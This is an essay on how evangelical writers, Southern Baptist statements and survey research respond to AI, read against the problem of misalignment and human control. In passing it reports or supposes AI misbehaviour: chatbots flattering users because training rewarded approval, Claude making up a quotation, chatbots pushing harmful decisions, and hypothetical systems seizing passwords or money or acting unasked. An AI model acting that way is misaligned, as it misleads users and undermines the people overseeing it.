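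Moore applied Isaiah's story of the carpenter to companion chatbots in *Chatbot Companionship Will Make Our Loneliness Crisis Worse* (2025). He described idols as technology people build to satisfy spiritual longings, and argued that an artificial friend fails as a wooden god does, because it has the features of a person but nobody is there. The chatbot tells users what they want to hear, so their conversations with it are "only an echo of ourselves". Moore also referred to the speaking image in Revelation 13. He interpreted the beast as humanity, which declares itself a god and demands worship, and the image of the beast as only its mouthpiece.

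Moore may well be right about loneliness, but "echo" poorly describes a flattering chatbot, which, unlike an echo, has a tendency of its own. It usually flatters because its training rewarded answers that people liked, and it may keep flattering a user who has asked it to be blunt. Moore assumes that the companies want this, and perhaps some do. Others wanted a helpful system and got one that produces answers that win approval, much as the furniture shop wanted satisfied customers and got closed complaints. Moore takes the flattery as proof that the machine is empty, but it could equally be a mild case of misalignment.

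### Torrey's self-carving idol

Torrey (2026) argues in *There Is No Breath in Them* that AI removes the labour of making an idol. An ancient idolater had to carve his god himself, but AI adjusts itself to whatever each user wants with hardly any effort on the user's part. "The idol can refine itself while we are sleeping," he writes. He connects this with cases in which chatbots invented citations, told people to fire their lawyers or led them to catastrophic decisions about ending their lives. Torrey is an engineer at Apple and a ruling elder of a Presbyterian church in Austin, Texas. His article appeared in the magazine Modern Reformation in June 2026, when the Presbyterian Church in America was considering a study committee on AI.

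Torrey changes the biblical picture more than he admits, because his idol changes its shape to keep its worshipper, whereas Jeremiah's cannot even walk. He writes that AI was "bent on" becoming the most perfect idol imaginable for its user. Later he advises Christians to be cautious about describing AI in human terms, in case they forget that it has "no breath", meaning the breath that God gave to the first man in Genesis 2:7. This is sensible advice, but he had not followed it when he wrote "bent on", because he needed some way to describe a machine that reliably moves towards a result. He could have called it goal-directed without implying that it has this breath.

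Torrey also retells the story of the golden calf. When Moses demanded an explanation, his brother Aaron said that he had thrown the people's gold into the fire, "and out came this calf" (Exodus 32:24). Torrey rightly treats this as an example of shifting the blame, since Aaron had shaped the calf with a tool (32:4). An engineer who trains a large AI model is also responsible for what comes out, but Aaron's excuse would be partly true for her because she did not choose all of the model's behaviour.

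Torrey does not take the story in that direction or discuss superintelligence. The temptations he has in mind are plagiarism, explicit content, laziness and the wish for approval, and he wants pastors and parents to attend to the hearts of the people in their care. He thinks Christians need not avoid AI, because the Israelites used the same materials for idols as for the temple and the ark of the covenant. To explain why idols attract us, he returns to the inert kind and says that deaf and mute gods make no demands on our lives. That explanation fits a statue better than a product that adapts itself to keep people coming back.

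### From tool to authority

Some evangelicals call AI both a tool and an idol, and one commentary explains how it could be both. In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked an audience at Davos what would happen to a religion of the book when the greatest expert on the book is AI. The Western Journal's *Christians Must Show Why AI Code Can Never Replace God's Creation* replies to him. It comes from the Washington Stand, the news and commentary outlet of the conservative Family Research Council. The commentary argues that AI is moving "from tool to authority", and that it stops being a tool when people let it answer questions about identity, purpose and meaning that they once took to God, their parents or their community. It cites Romans 1:25, where Paul condemns people who exchanged the truth about God for a lie and worshipped created things.

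On this account, AI becomes an idol because of what people let it do, even if the machine itself doesn't change. The writer says this happens through convenience and "not by coercion". If so, people can reverse it by refusing to give AI that authority, and the writer accordingly asks Christians to use the technology without surrendering their judgement to it. But refusal only works if the system depends on people to grant it authority. A system that acquired passwords or money without permission would have power over people who had never trusted it with anything.

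The commentary includes several predictions about very capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI describes "building a brain for the world", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagines AI-enabled biology that might double the human lifespan. The writer cites these statements as evidence that technologists regard the human being as "improvable hardware", and also warns that China, Russia and Iran are using AI for surveillance and repression. The writer therefore sees danger in a false view of humanity and in deliberate misuse by hostile governments, but does not discuss whether anyone could control the "brain".

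Idolatry could be a useful way to think about that question. Suppose a company's leaders do not know how to control the system they are building, and expect a later, smarter system to work it out for them. Like the carpenter in Isaiah 44, they would be hoping for rescue from something they had made. The carpenter is only ridiculous, because his log will never do anything, but the company's leaders would be endangering other people, and the danger would grow as their system became more capable.

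### Whether AI competes with God for trust

The complaint that users give AI the trust they owe to God is partly a psychological claim. If AI and God compete for the same trust, thinking about God should make AI less attractive, and spending time with AI should weaken faith. Researchers have tested both predictions, though neither test quite measures idolatry.

People use religious language about AI. *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) examined tweets by people who used that phrase about a piece of luck, such as getting a job from an app, finding an audience for a post or, in one case, getting an empty row on a long flight. Singler regards the tweets as signs of an implicitly religious way of thinking about AI. However, some were surely jokes, which are weak evidence of what people trust.

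In the best-known experiments, thinking about God seemed to make people more accepting of AI, the opposite of what a rivalry between the two would suggest. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, ran eight experiments, registered in advance, with 2,462 participants. They prompted some participants to think about God and compared their willingness to follow recommendations from AI and from people. Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, an article from Cutright's own university, describes some of the prompts. In one study, participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that suggested God or secular music. The recommendations concerned choices ranging from films and food to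 mutual funds and dental procedures.

Participants who had God in mind relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider AI. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how fallible humans are and leads them to discount human advice. They also tested whether people become more open to AI because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that. Cutright told her university that people still did not prefer AI, but that their preference for human advice weakened until the choice was probably "closer to 50/50 in many situations". The researchers also found a matching pattern in the use of automated financial advisers in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries.

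If this is right, AI draws trust away from other people rather than from God. An evangelical might find that more troubling, because a sermon on human weakness could lead the congregation to trust chatbots more. That response would also be a mistake in reasoning. Fallible people build AI systems, so human fallibility is a reason to doubt those systems too.

But the effect may not exist. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the original study's five online experiments, following its procedures closely. (The lead author is Don Moore, not the columnist.) They could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the five. FORRT's catalogue entry on the original study, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02,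 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the replications, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moore and colleagues did not attempt the other three experiments and could not say why the published effects did not appear. They concluded that the evidence was "less compelling" than the original paper claimed.

In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the effect might depend on whether participants properly carried out the task meant to make them think about God, and on what they already thought of AI. But an effect that appears only among attentive people with particular attitudes would be a smaller finding than the one they reported in 2023. The financial data from 21 countries remain, but they cannot show that thinking about God causes anyone to use an automated adviser. These experiments are too weak a basis for an argument about idolatry in either direction.

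Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence for rivalry in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*. They suggest that people turn to God partly for practical help, for instance when they are ill or short of money, and may turn to him less when machines seem able to provide it. Across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, the importance of religion fell by about 3% a decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in those with few. In New Zealand surveys that followed people for eleven years, those whose jobs were one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI had 45% lower odds of believing in God.

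The New Zealand study measured "exposure to AI" loosely, by how important computer programming was to each person's occupation, and most programmers in 2009 were not working with AI. The researchers did control for income, age, politics and exposure to several sciences, and found that belief also declined slightly within the same person as exposure rose. The evidence from industrial robots is also doubtful, because robots might make a town richer or change who lives there, but it is hard to imagine anyone giving a welding arm the trust they owe to God.

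Jackson and colleagues also had 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or ordinary science and rate how each had affected their religious conviction. Those who read about AI reported lower conviction, and the difference was much larger among religious participants. They also associated AI less with the laws of nature, which accounted for the effect on conviction in the researchers' analysis. This comes closer to the prophets' concern, since the participants seem to have seen AI as exceeding ordinary human limits. However, participants judged the effect on their own faith just after reading a few paragraphs, and people are not very good at judging such effects.

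Surveys of religious people have produced mixed results. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI. It measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and asked 411 religious Americans whether AI seemed a threat. The researchers considered belief in the image of God and an aversion to "playing God" as possible explanations. Both closely match what evangelicals say about AI and its builders.

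Yet religious Americans also ask AI for moral advice more often than other Americans do. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies, conducted in March and September 2025, that surveyed 695 people in total. The more often people prayed and attended services, the more often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. The correlations were moderate, at 0.31 and 0.33, and held after controlling for age, education, income and politics. More than half the participants were Christians, but the researchers did not separate evangelicals from the rest.

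Most of the link arose because religious participants sought moral advice more often from non-religious sources in general, not just from AI. This accounted for roughly 78% of the indirect effect in the March study and 65% in September. Someone who consults her sister, her doctor and a chatbot about a difficult decision has not obviously made an idol of any of them. The rest came mainly from a belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions, which is much closer to what evangelicals condemn. But in September, religious practice no longer clearly predicted that belief once Zheng and colleagues controlled for demographic differences. Their data also cannot establish causation, because participants answered all the questions in a single sitting.

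These surveys are compatible, because people can regard a thing as a threat and still consult it. The biblical writers mostly accused believers, not atheists, of idolatry, so they would not have been surprised to see devout people take their questions to a chatbot. For example, after Aaron made the golden calf, he built an altar in front of it and announced a feast to the Lord (Exodus 32:5).

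## Southern Baptist and other evangelical statements from 2023 to mid-2026

The columnists and essayists who called AI an idol spoke for themselves, but evangelical organisations also took collective positions on AI between June 2023 and July 2026, through a convention resolution, a guide for churches, letters to politicians and two joint statements. The Southern Baptist texts are mostly about human dignity and church work. Other evangelical leaders called more directly for AI systems to be controlled, in two documents they signed in 2025.

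### The Southern Baptist resolution of June 2023

Messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on AI at their meeting in New Orleans on 13–14 June 2023, a little over six months after the release of ChatGPT. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* presented it as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. The resolution has nine "Whereas" clauses that give background and seven clauses that state what the messengers resolved.

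The messengers kept the 2019 position that human beings alone must answer for how they develop and use AI. The same clause makes a new point by describing AI tools as "designed with distinct values and purposes in mind" and able to shape the people who use them. The 2019 statement had mostly addressed good and bad *uses*. The messengers now recognised that a product can do harm even when its user means no harm. A teenager who opens a video app to learn a guitar chord may still be watching at midnight because the app was designed to hold his attention.

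In that example, the purpose belongs to the designers. The resolution contains nothing about purposes that a system might acquire in training without anyone designing them, which is the case that worries misalignment researchers.

The messengers expected AI to surpass human ability "in particular ways". Although the technology had improved a great deal since 2019, this forecast was more cautious than the one that year, when the signers wrote that AI would "far surpass many human abilities". The messengers warned of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" if people used AI without godly wisdom, and complained that companies often deploy technology merely for profit and efficiency, in ways that harm human dignity. They also asked users to be honest and never to deceive or exploit others for unjust gain or power.

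The messengers called on leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. They did not propose a law, a regulator or a pre-release test. The word "maintain" is helpful because it extends the duty of care to products already on sale, and a reader could take it to include keeping them under control. But the messengers did not explain the word, and a company could agree to the whole clause without changing its practices.

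About two weeks before the meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by prominent researchers and company heads. The resolution does not mention extinction, loss of control or systems with unintended goals. The omission is weak evidence of what Southern Baptists thought about those dangers. The drafters had little time to respond, and the messengers were trying to avoid both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection" of the technology. They also confessed that no invention could usurp God's sovereignty, which may have made a warning about extinction seem less urgent. Southern Baptist documents from two and three years later are better evidence, because by then there had been plenty of time to consider the warning.

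### The ERLC's guide for churches

The convention's public policy commission, the ERLC, followed the resolution with a practical guide, *The Work of Our Hands* (2025). The guide has six theological principles and twelve situations that a pastor might face, with the 2019 statement and the 2023 resolution as appendices.

One of the six principles is that "AI is not a neutral tool". According to the document, technology carries the values of the surrounding culture, especially efficiency and convenience, and gradually teaches its users to share them. For example, a seminary student who asks AI to summarise his commentaries saves several hours but misses the slow reading that was supposed to form him as a pastor. The document's other, more technical reason is that developers train these systems in ways that favour particular interpretations and beliefs, some of them possibly opposed to Baptist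 convictions. A pastor who accepts this has to examine the system as well as his own motives for using it.

The advice is often specific. In one case, a church has software that uses AI to gather information about visitors from outside sources, beyond what they wrote on their welcome cards. The church is told not to use that feature, because the visitors never agreed to it and because it is hard to remove what a system has learned from data once it has been trained. The second reason implies that users of a machine learning system may be unable to undo what they have done with it.

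They are less thorough about an AI assistant for a young church planter who is overwhelmed by administration. They want him to make sure that nobody mistakes the assistant for a member of staff, and to consider whether a volunteer would have liked the work. They also warn that such tools make mistakes, but they do not discuss what the assistant should be allowed to do. An assistant that can send emails, alter records and pay bills might do any of these things unasked, and he would need a way to notice and stop it. A small church could deal with this version of the control problem without knowing anything about superintelligence.

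In the last case, a lonely teenager has become attached to a chatbot, and his parents have found conversations about sexuality and self-harm. The guide recommends honest conversation, shared access to his devices, parental controls and professional help. It also objects to companies "rolling out AI 'agents'", on the grounds that the word blurs the line between people and machines. It seems to read "agent" as a claim that the product has a will or a conscience. This would teach a pastor to distrust the word, whereas knowing what engineers mean by it would lead him to ask what goal the system has and who can stop it.

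### Letters to Washington in 2025

Some evangelicals outside the Southern Baptist Convention's leadership did write about machines that people might not be able to control. On 21 May 2025, the ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter. Moore, who is not the columnist Russell Moore, leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) includes the full letter and the names of those who signed later. None of the signers is listed as an officer of the Southern Baptist Convention.

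The letter is enthusiastic about AI and about Trump, whom the signers believed Divine Providence had chosen to guide it. They wanted the United States to win the AI race and asked him to set up an advisory council that would include people of faith. They hoped the government would stop "nefarious actors" from using AI to do harm, which is a concern about misuse. In a separate request, they wrote that the country should quickly develop tools for medicine and other practical uses, but should not build autonomous machines, more intelligent than people, "that nobody knows how to control".

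The word "nobody" includes the companies that build the machines, so misuse cannot be the only danger the signers had in mind. They also contrasted these machines with tools, whereas the 2019 signers had called AI in general a tool.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, may have influenced the letter's wording. In *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Perrigo reports that the institute's representatives shared the letter with journalists, and he sees it as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. He also describes the White House's AI team as full of advisers who dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. The signers were therefore disagreeing with an administration they admired, which suggests that they meant what they signed, whoever drafted it.

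The signers' two demands are hard to combine. They wrote that there was "no alternative" to winning the race, but also that victory must not come at any cost. The letter implies that American companies should not build a system they do not know how to control, even if that were the only way to stay ahead of China. But the signers did not consider what the government should do if a rival then went ahead with one.

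The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which represents evangelicals from many denominations, concentrated on more immediate harms. In early summer 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The NAE's president, Walter Kim, joined other religious leaders in opposing it in a letter from the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025). They wanted states to remain free to protect children, act against fake sexual images of real people and defend workers from decisions by algorithms that nobody could inspect. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," they wrote, calling AI a tool to be stewarded "like fire, language, or law".

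People can lose control of a fire without wishing anyone harm, but the coalition did not pursue the comparison. The National Association of Evangelicals came a little closer to this idea in its own announcement, *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, which says AI has "unintended consequences" even when people use it for good purposes. That covers mistakes as well as misuse, and could cover misalignment, though the announcement gives no examples.

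The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The National Association of Evangelicals also celebrated the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove sexually explicit images published without consent, and followed a bill to protect children online. Before a hearing in the House of Representatives, it joined a coalition that asked lawmakers to keep chatbots from reinforcing self-harm or addiction. This last request concerns how chatbots behave, whatever their makers intended. The association had also recorded a podcast with Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the policy work it described to its members did not include preventing loss of control over AI.

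### What "human control" meant in Rome

In October 2025 Kim and Johnnie Moore joined about forty religious leaders, scholars and AI experts at a summit in Rome. The sponsor, the American Security Foundation, had invited Catholics, Jews and Latter-day Saints as well as evangelicals. According to Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025), the two days of discussion ended on 22 October with the signing of a joint statement. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives the date as 23 October.

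The signers listed five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. They also wrote that people of faith should help ensure that AI is and remains "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". The Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington, whose president signed the statement, used the same words in an announcement (EPPC, 2025).

"Human control" here could mean that governments stop people from using AI to harm others, that the public restrains the companies that build it, or that people can correct and stop the systems themselves. AI safety researchers usually mean the last of these. Calvin University's catalogue summary of the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025) has "responsible human control", and "responsible" shifts attention towards the character of the people in charge.

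Several participants were thinking about what people might do with AI. Kristine Torjesen, the president of the science and faith organisation BioLogos, signed the statement and published an article explaining why. Christian Daily quotes her concern about facial recognition that helps people find and harm ethnic and religious minorities. She also wanted an international ban on AI that wages war autonomously.

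Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, told Deseret News that religious people should use their power as consumers to make AI labs change. He mentioned an AI model that had become antisemitic and whose designers said they did not know why. He concluded that a model could just as easily become biased against Christians or other believers. He could also have concluded that the designers did not fully control their system, and that customer pressure might not give them that control.

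The signers were most explicit about superintelligence, by which they meant AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They called for a "moral red line" against developing it until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". Because "controllable" describes the system, the red line would forbid a company from building a machine it could not stop, even if the company obeyed every law and sold only to decent customers. In this passage at least, "human control" must therefore include control over the systems themselves.

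The condition closely resembles one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. That statement, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Rome signers also required agreement, but in the passage Christian Daily quotes, they wrote only "until we agree" and didn't specify who would judge the evidence. A company confident in its own safety tests could more easily claim to have met the Rome condition than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

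The passage ends, "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." The 2019 signers thought AI was a tool by its nature, while the Rome signers thought it might not remain one. The Western Journal commentary on Harari also argued that AI could stop being a tool, but it said this happened when people gave AI authority. The Rome signers feared that companies would build something that "moves beyond tools", which could happen whether or not the public trusted it.

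Under this definition, a tool is something that people can direct and stop using, so engineers can test whether a particular AI system is one. The older definition counts everything people make as a tool, so calling AI a tool in that sense doesn't show whether it will obey. The signers could adopt the newer definition without believing that a machine would ever become a moral agent.

The evangelicals who later promoted the statement gave little attention to the red line. The National Association of Evangelicals' account of the summit covers the five principles, independent evaluation, the protection of children and safeguards against AI replacing human relationships and spiritual authorities, but omits superintelligence. It also calls the document the Rome Call for AI Ethics, the name of a 2020 declaration that the signers had cited.

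The summit's main practical project was a tool that would question AI models and grade how accurately they portrayed religion, a narrower aim than controlling them. Computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities were to design it. When many of the participants met again in Athens in May 2026, they launched an initiative called Moral Compass. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, it will develop ways to assess AI systems' "alignment with ethical and religious values". Safety researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean whether a system pursues the goals that people intended. A chatbot could describe every religion fairly and still be misaligned in this sense, for example if it deleted a church's records when asked to tidy them.

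In July 2026 Kim defended the coalition's work in the Wall Street Journal. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, he wrote that regulation "can be a guardrail, not a brake". He argued that markets alone would not protect children, truth or human dignity, and that "we must shape AI before it shapes us". The guardrail metaphor may suit rules about privacy or chatbots, but the statement he had signed in Rome calls for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met, which would be a brake.

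### What Protestant churchgoers think

These leaders may not share the concerns of ordinary churchgoers. In April 2026 Lifeway Research, the research arm of the Southern Baptist publisher Lifeway, released *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*. The report covers an online survey, conducted from 2 to 7 September 2025, of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. The researchers recruited respondents from a national panel, balanced the sample by age, region, education and other characteristics, and put the margin of error at 3.2 percentage points.

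In the best-known result, 61% of people agreed with the sentence "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity" (30% strongly and 31% somewhat), while 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure. Concern was more common among people who met the four-statement test of evangelical belief (67%) than among those who did not (55%), and more common among Baptists (62%) than Methodists (48%).

The sentence is too general to show what worried them. One person might have been thinking of sermons written by ChatGPT, another of a chatbot that teaches bad doctrine. Someone who feared that AI would escape human control might have disagreed with the sentence if she thought the church would survive it. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and this one mentions only concern, so the true level of worry may be somewhat lower than 61%.

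Among churchgoers, 44% agreed that they saw nothing wrong with their own pastor using AI to help prepare sermons, and 43% disagreed. Those with evangelical beliefs were less likely to agree than the rest (40% against 49%). Lifeway Research also surveyed 1,003 Protestant pastors by phone that month, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity*. Christianity Today (2026) reported that the research found widespread scepticism about AI's reliability.

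Many concerned churchgoers did not want their pastor to preach about AI. Only 42% of the whole sample said they would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to it. Men were much more interested than women (51% to 34%), and people under 50 were more interested than older members. A pastor who wants to explain the risks of AI may therefore find his older members less eager to hear about them.

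### The Brentwood Statement

The same month Lifeway published the survey, Southern Baptist pastors, professors and representatives of every convention entity met at Lifeway's headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, to draft a new statement. Jason Thacker, who led the 2019 project, was again the principal drafter. Lifeway Christian Resources released the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) in June. It thanks the heads of the convention's agencies and seminaries for their cooperation and support, but the messengers did not vote on it, so it has no more formal authority than the 2019 statement.

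The drafters begin their account of technology by writing that "Technology is a tool, and we are responsible for our use of it", and add in the same sentence that all tools reflect and push the values of their creators and of the wider culture. They want Christians to go beyond "simplistic understandings" of technology, and they repeat that AI tools are not morally neutral. So they do not think calling AI a tool settles what kind of danger it poses.

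The next sentence is the most relevant to misalignment. It acknowledges that technology has "unintended consequences that cannot always be foreseen". This goes further than saying that tools carry their makers' values, because a consequence that nobody foresaw may not reflect anyone's values. The statement then turns to how technology shapes people's view of God and of themselves, rather than to how Christians should deal with a system whose behaviour surprises its makers.

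The words "not moral subjects" come from a passage on missions and evangelism. The passage says AI tools cannot experience "God's saving message for humanity", so a church should not present them as substitutes for missionaries. Russell Moore similarly argues that a chatbot cannot preach because it has not been redeemed. The claim is about who can receive and pass on salvation, and a system that cannot receive salvation might still pursue a goal very effectively.

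The drafters also write that the image of God "is manifested in" human capacities, including reason and relationships. This is probably consistent with the 2023 resolution, which criticised accounts of humanity that rest on capacities, because the drafters also write that human worth comes from God's love and his decision to set people apart. On their view, reason is one sign of the image, and a machine would not acquire the image by reasoning well.

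The statement is sensible as a guide to ministry. It says ministers should disclose their use of AI to their colleagues and congregations, check its output, protect private information and never let it replace counselling or personal discipleship. It gives no guidance on war, employment, government regulation or AI that might escape human control. These omissions are mostly a matter of scope, since the statement says it builds on the broader documents of 2019 and 2023 to fill a gap about ministry. But those documents did not deal with loss of control either.

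### The 2026 annual meeting

Before Southern Baptists met in Orlando on 9–10 June 2026, Baptist Press (2026) announced that the proposed resolutions would address artificial intelligence among other cultural topics. However, none of the eleven titles it listed mentions AI. The closest is a resolution on the gathered church "in a digital age".

Messengers adopted all eleven resolutions. *On the Nature and Importance of the Physically Gathered Church* (Southern Baptist Convention, 2026) affirms that churches may use digital technology responsibly, but says that watching online is no substitute for meeting in person and rules out virtual baptism and communion. The text refers throughout to "digital technologies and platforms" and never to AI. Hunter Baker, who chaired the Resolutions Committee, told reporters that it had been very important to prioritise this subject. Baptist Press (2026) quotes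 him on people who simply tune in to YouTube, a concern that would have made sense before ChatGPT existed.

Messengers may have cared about AI even though there was no resolution on it. The committee worked only from what Southern Baptists submitted, and it used eighteen of the more than forty submissions to produce the eleven resolutions. The 2023 resolution was still the convention's only one devoted to AI that summer, although the systems it described had changed enormously.

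### How the wording changed

The three main Southern Baptist texts have enough in common to compare directly.

| Text | On neutrality | On agency |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 statement | The signers deny that "the use of AI is morally neutral" | Technology "is not a moral agent" |
| 2023 resolution | AI tools have "distinct values and purposes" by design | Humans "alone" are "distinct moral agents" |
| 2026 Brentwood Statement | "These tools are not morally neutral" | AI tools "are not moral subjects" |

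The 2019 statement held that the use of AI is not neutral, and by 2026 the Brentwood Statement held that the tool itself is not. The 2019 preamble did mention design, but a Christian who followed that statement's wording would mainly have examined his own intentions. The Brentwood Statement would lead him to examine the product too, which is closer to what safety researchers do. This is still incomplete, because it directs him to the values of the makers and their culture, and a system can be misaligned even when there is nothing wrong with its makers' values, as in the furniture shop example.

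The position on agency hardly changed in seven years. Machines became far more capable, but the drafters had no reason to revise their denial, because they had never based it on what machines could do. The change from "agent" to "subject" may have been accidental, but by 2026 technology companies were selling products they called agents, and the new word lets a pastor say that such a product is not a moral subject without seeming to deny that it acts.

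## Protestant critics of the claim that AI is only a tool

The Brentwood drafters conceded that AI tools carry their makers' values but still called them tools. Other Protestants think the word "tool" leaves out too much. Some object that technology changes its users whatever they do with it, or that a system which learns is no longer quite a tool. Others follow the French Protestant Jacques Ellul, who believed that no one controlled technology any longer, and a few suspect that spiritual powers are at work in it. Only some of these objections are reasons to fear a machine that pursues goals nobody gave it.

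The view these critics reject has a respectable theological basis. Jason Thacker, in *What Does the Bible Say about Technology?*, calls technology "a tool that helps us live out our God-given callings". A contributor to TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain and Faith* (2026) treats tools as part of a human ingenuity that "images God by harnessing creation", and quotes 1 Timothy 4:4, which teaches that everything God created is good if people receive it with thanksgiving. On this view, a Christian who refuses a useful program out of vague suspicion is refusing a gift from God.

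### How chatbots shape their users

In *Wise and Helpful Ways for Christians To Experiment With AI* (2026), the Canadian blogger Tim Challies described using two AI products, Claude and Perplexity, to summarise videos, proofread his articles, search about 7,000 Puritan works and find subjects that his church's songs neglected. He was happy to have AI as "an assistant, but not a substitute". He also warned readers that AI can flatter them and make things up. A Bible reading plan that Claude made for him included a quotation attributed to the Victorian bishop J. C. Ryle. When Challies asked Claude to check it, Claude replied that it had made the quotation up. He advised people not to say please or thank you to AI.

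Andrew Noble replied that July in *How AI Calculators Become Our Companions*, published by Mere Orthodoxy. Noble is a doctoral student in theology and technology at the University of Nottingham, and he uses AI a great deal. He thought that the advice was good but that Challies had overlooked the argument of his own 2011 book, *The Next Story*, where Challies wrote that a technology "changes the entire environment it operates in".

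Both men took this idea from two twentieth-century critics of the media. Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian Catholic, held that a medium affects people mainly through its form. He compared its content to the meat a burglar carries to distract a watchdog. Neil Postman changed McLuhan's slogan, "the medium is the message", to "the medium is the metaphor", meaning that people come to understand the world in terms of the medium they use. His main example was television. Brett McCracken explains on *Are We Scrolling Ourselves to Death?*, a podcast from the evangelical publisher Crossway, that Postman thought television had made entertainment the priority in a culture that used to read and discuss newspapers.

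With a chatbot, the content is the recipe or the summary, and the medium is the chat. Noble points to the short pause before each reply, which looks like thought, and to the empty box for the user to type in, neither of which a calculator has. He thinks these features draw people from practical questions into personal ones. The theologian Brad Littlejohn, for example, asked Claude for software to help him manage his time, and it told him he was "trying to solve an anxiety problem with productivity hacks", which he admitted was accurate. Noble concludes that telling people to use AI "like a tool, not a person" is not enough, because the product's design encourages them to treat it as a person.

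Noble finds the same idea in the Bible. In Deuteronomy 11:10–16, Moses contrasts Egypt, where the Israelites irrigated their crops, with the promised land, where they will depend on rain. He then warns them not to worship other gods. Noble infers that every technological environment has its own temptations. That is a possible reading, though the warning concerns the place where the Israelites would have less technology.

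Noble's statistics are weaker than his examples. He cites a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT interactions in which the share of messages that merely expressed views or feelings rose from 8% to 12% between June 2024 and July 2025. Anthropic reports that only 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude are emotional. Noble sets this figure aside because it measures content and not the medium, but the ChatGPT study also measures content. He also writes that nobody can use a chatbot as a calculator without using it as a companion, but Challies seems to have used Claude only as a tool when he had it sort his receipts.

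Many evangelicals share Noble's general view. *The Medium Is the Mania*, in Modern Reformation, asks whether the digital tools people use to shape the world are shaping their users just as powerfully. *The End of Education As We Know It*, from IACE, an association of Christian educators, calls AI "not just a neutral tool we use for good or ill". This goes further than the Brentwood Statement's point about values, because even a chatbot with excellent values, built by devout Baptists, would still give a lonely person a box to type in.

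Defenders of the tool framing can reply that this way of talking hides human decisions. According to Noble, Anthropic first instructed its models not to impersonate people and later began training them to be like a "brilliant friend". He comments, "The medium shaped the message." But people at Anthropic made that change, and they could reverse it. Noble himself notes that Anthropic gives programmers a version of Claude that fills the screen with usage data instead of white space, which supports the reply. The reply corrects his wording but doesn't defeat his argument, because a product can shape its users even though somebody chose its design.

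The formation critique, as one might call it, refutes the assumption that AI does harm only when someone uses it badly, but the harm it describes is to the user's character and abilities. Noble mentions loneliness, an inflated ego and a weaker will. A chat window may encourage all of these, but the user can stop it by closing it, whereas a misaligned system might find another way to cause harm. An AI system that works through somebody's files overnight hardly needs a chat window. Noble writes that he is "not worried", because AI's side effects "cannot kill me or reduce me". That is a reasonable attitude for a Christian to take towards flattery, and he was not discussing anything more dangerous.

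One of Noble's examples does matter for control. He cites research in which doctors who had worked with AI for months became more accurate with its help but less accurate without it. A hospital whose doctors can no longer recognise a bad diagnosis has lost its main protection against a faulty system, whether that system is mistaken or misaligned. So a harmful culture could make a misaligned system harder to catch, though Noble doesn't discuss this.

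Challies was more practical. In his instructions for the receipts, he told Claude never to delete a file and to log every change, and he advised readers to make a backup first "just in case something goes terribly awry". He treated Claude as a tool, but one that might do something he had not asked for.

### AI as a trainee

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a contributor to the evangelical website Christ Over All objects to the word "tool" because of how engineers now build AI. The writer says that researchers lost much of their funding in the "AI winter" that began in 1974, and afterwards moved from a mechanistic idea of intelligence to one based on learning. The writer thinks this turned AI from "a tool that we control" into something closer to "a technology that we shepherd", and distinguishes a tool from a trainee.

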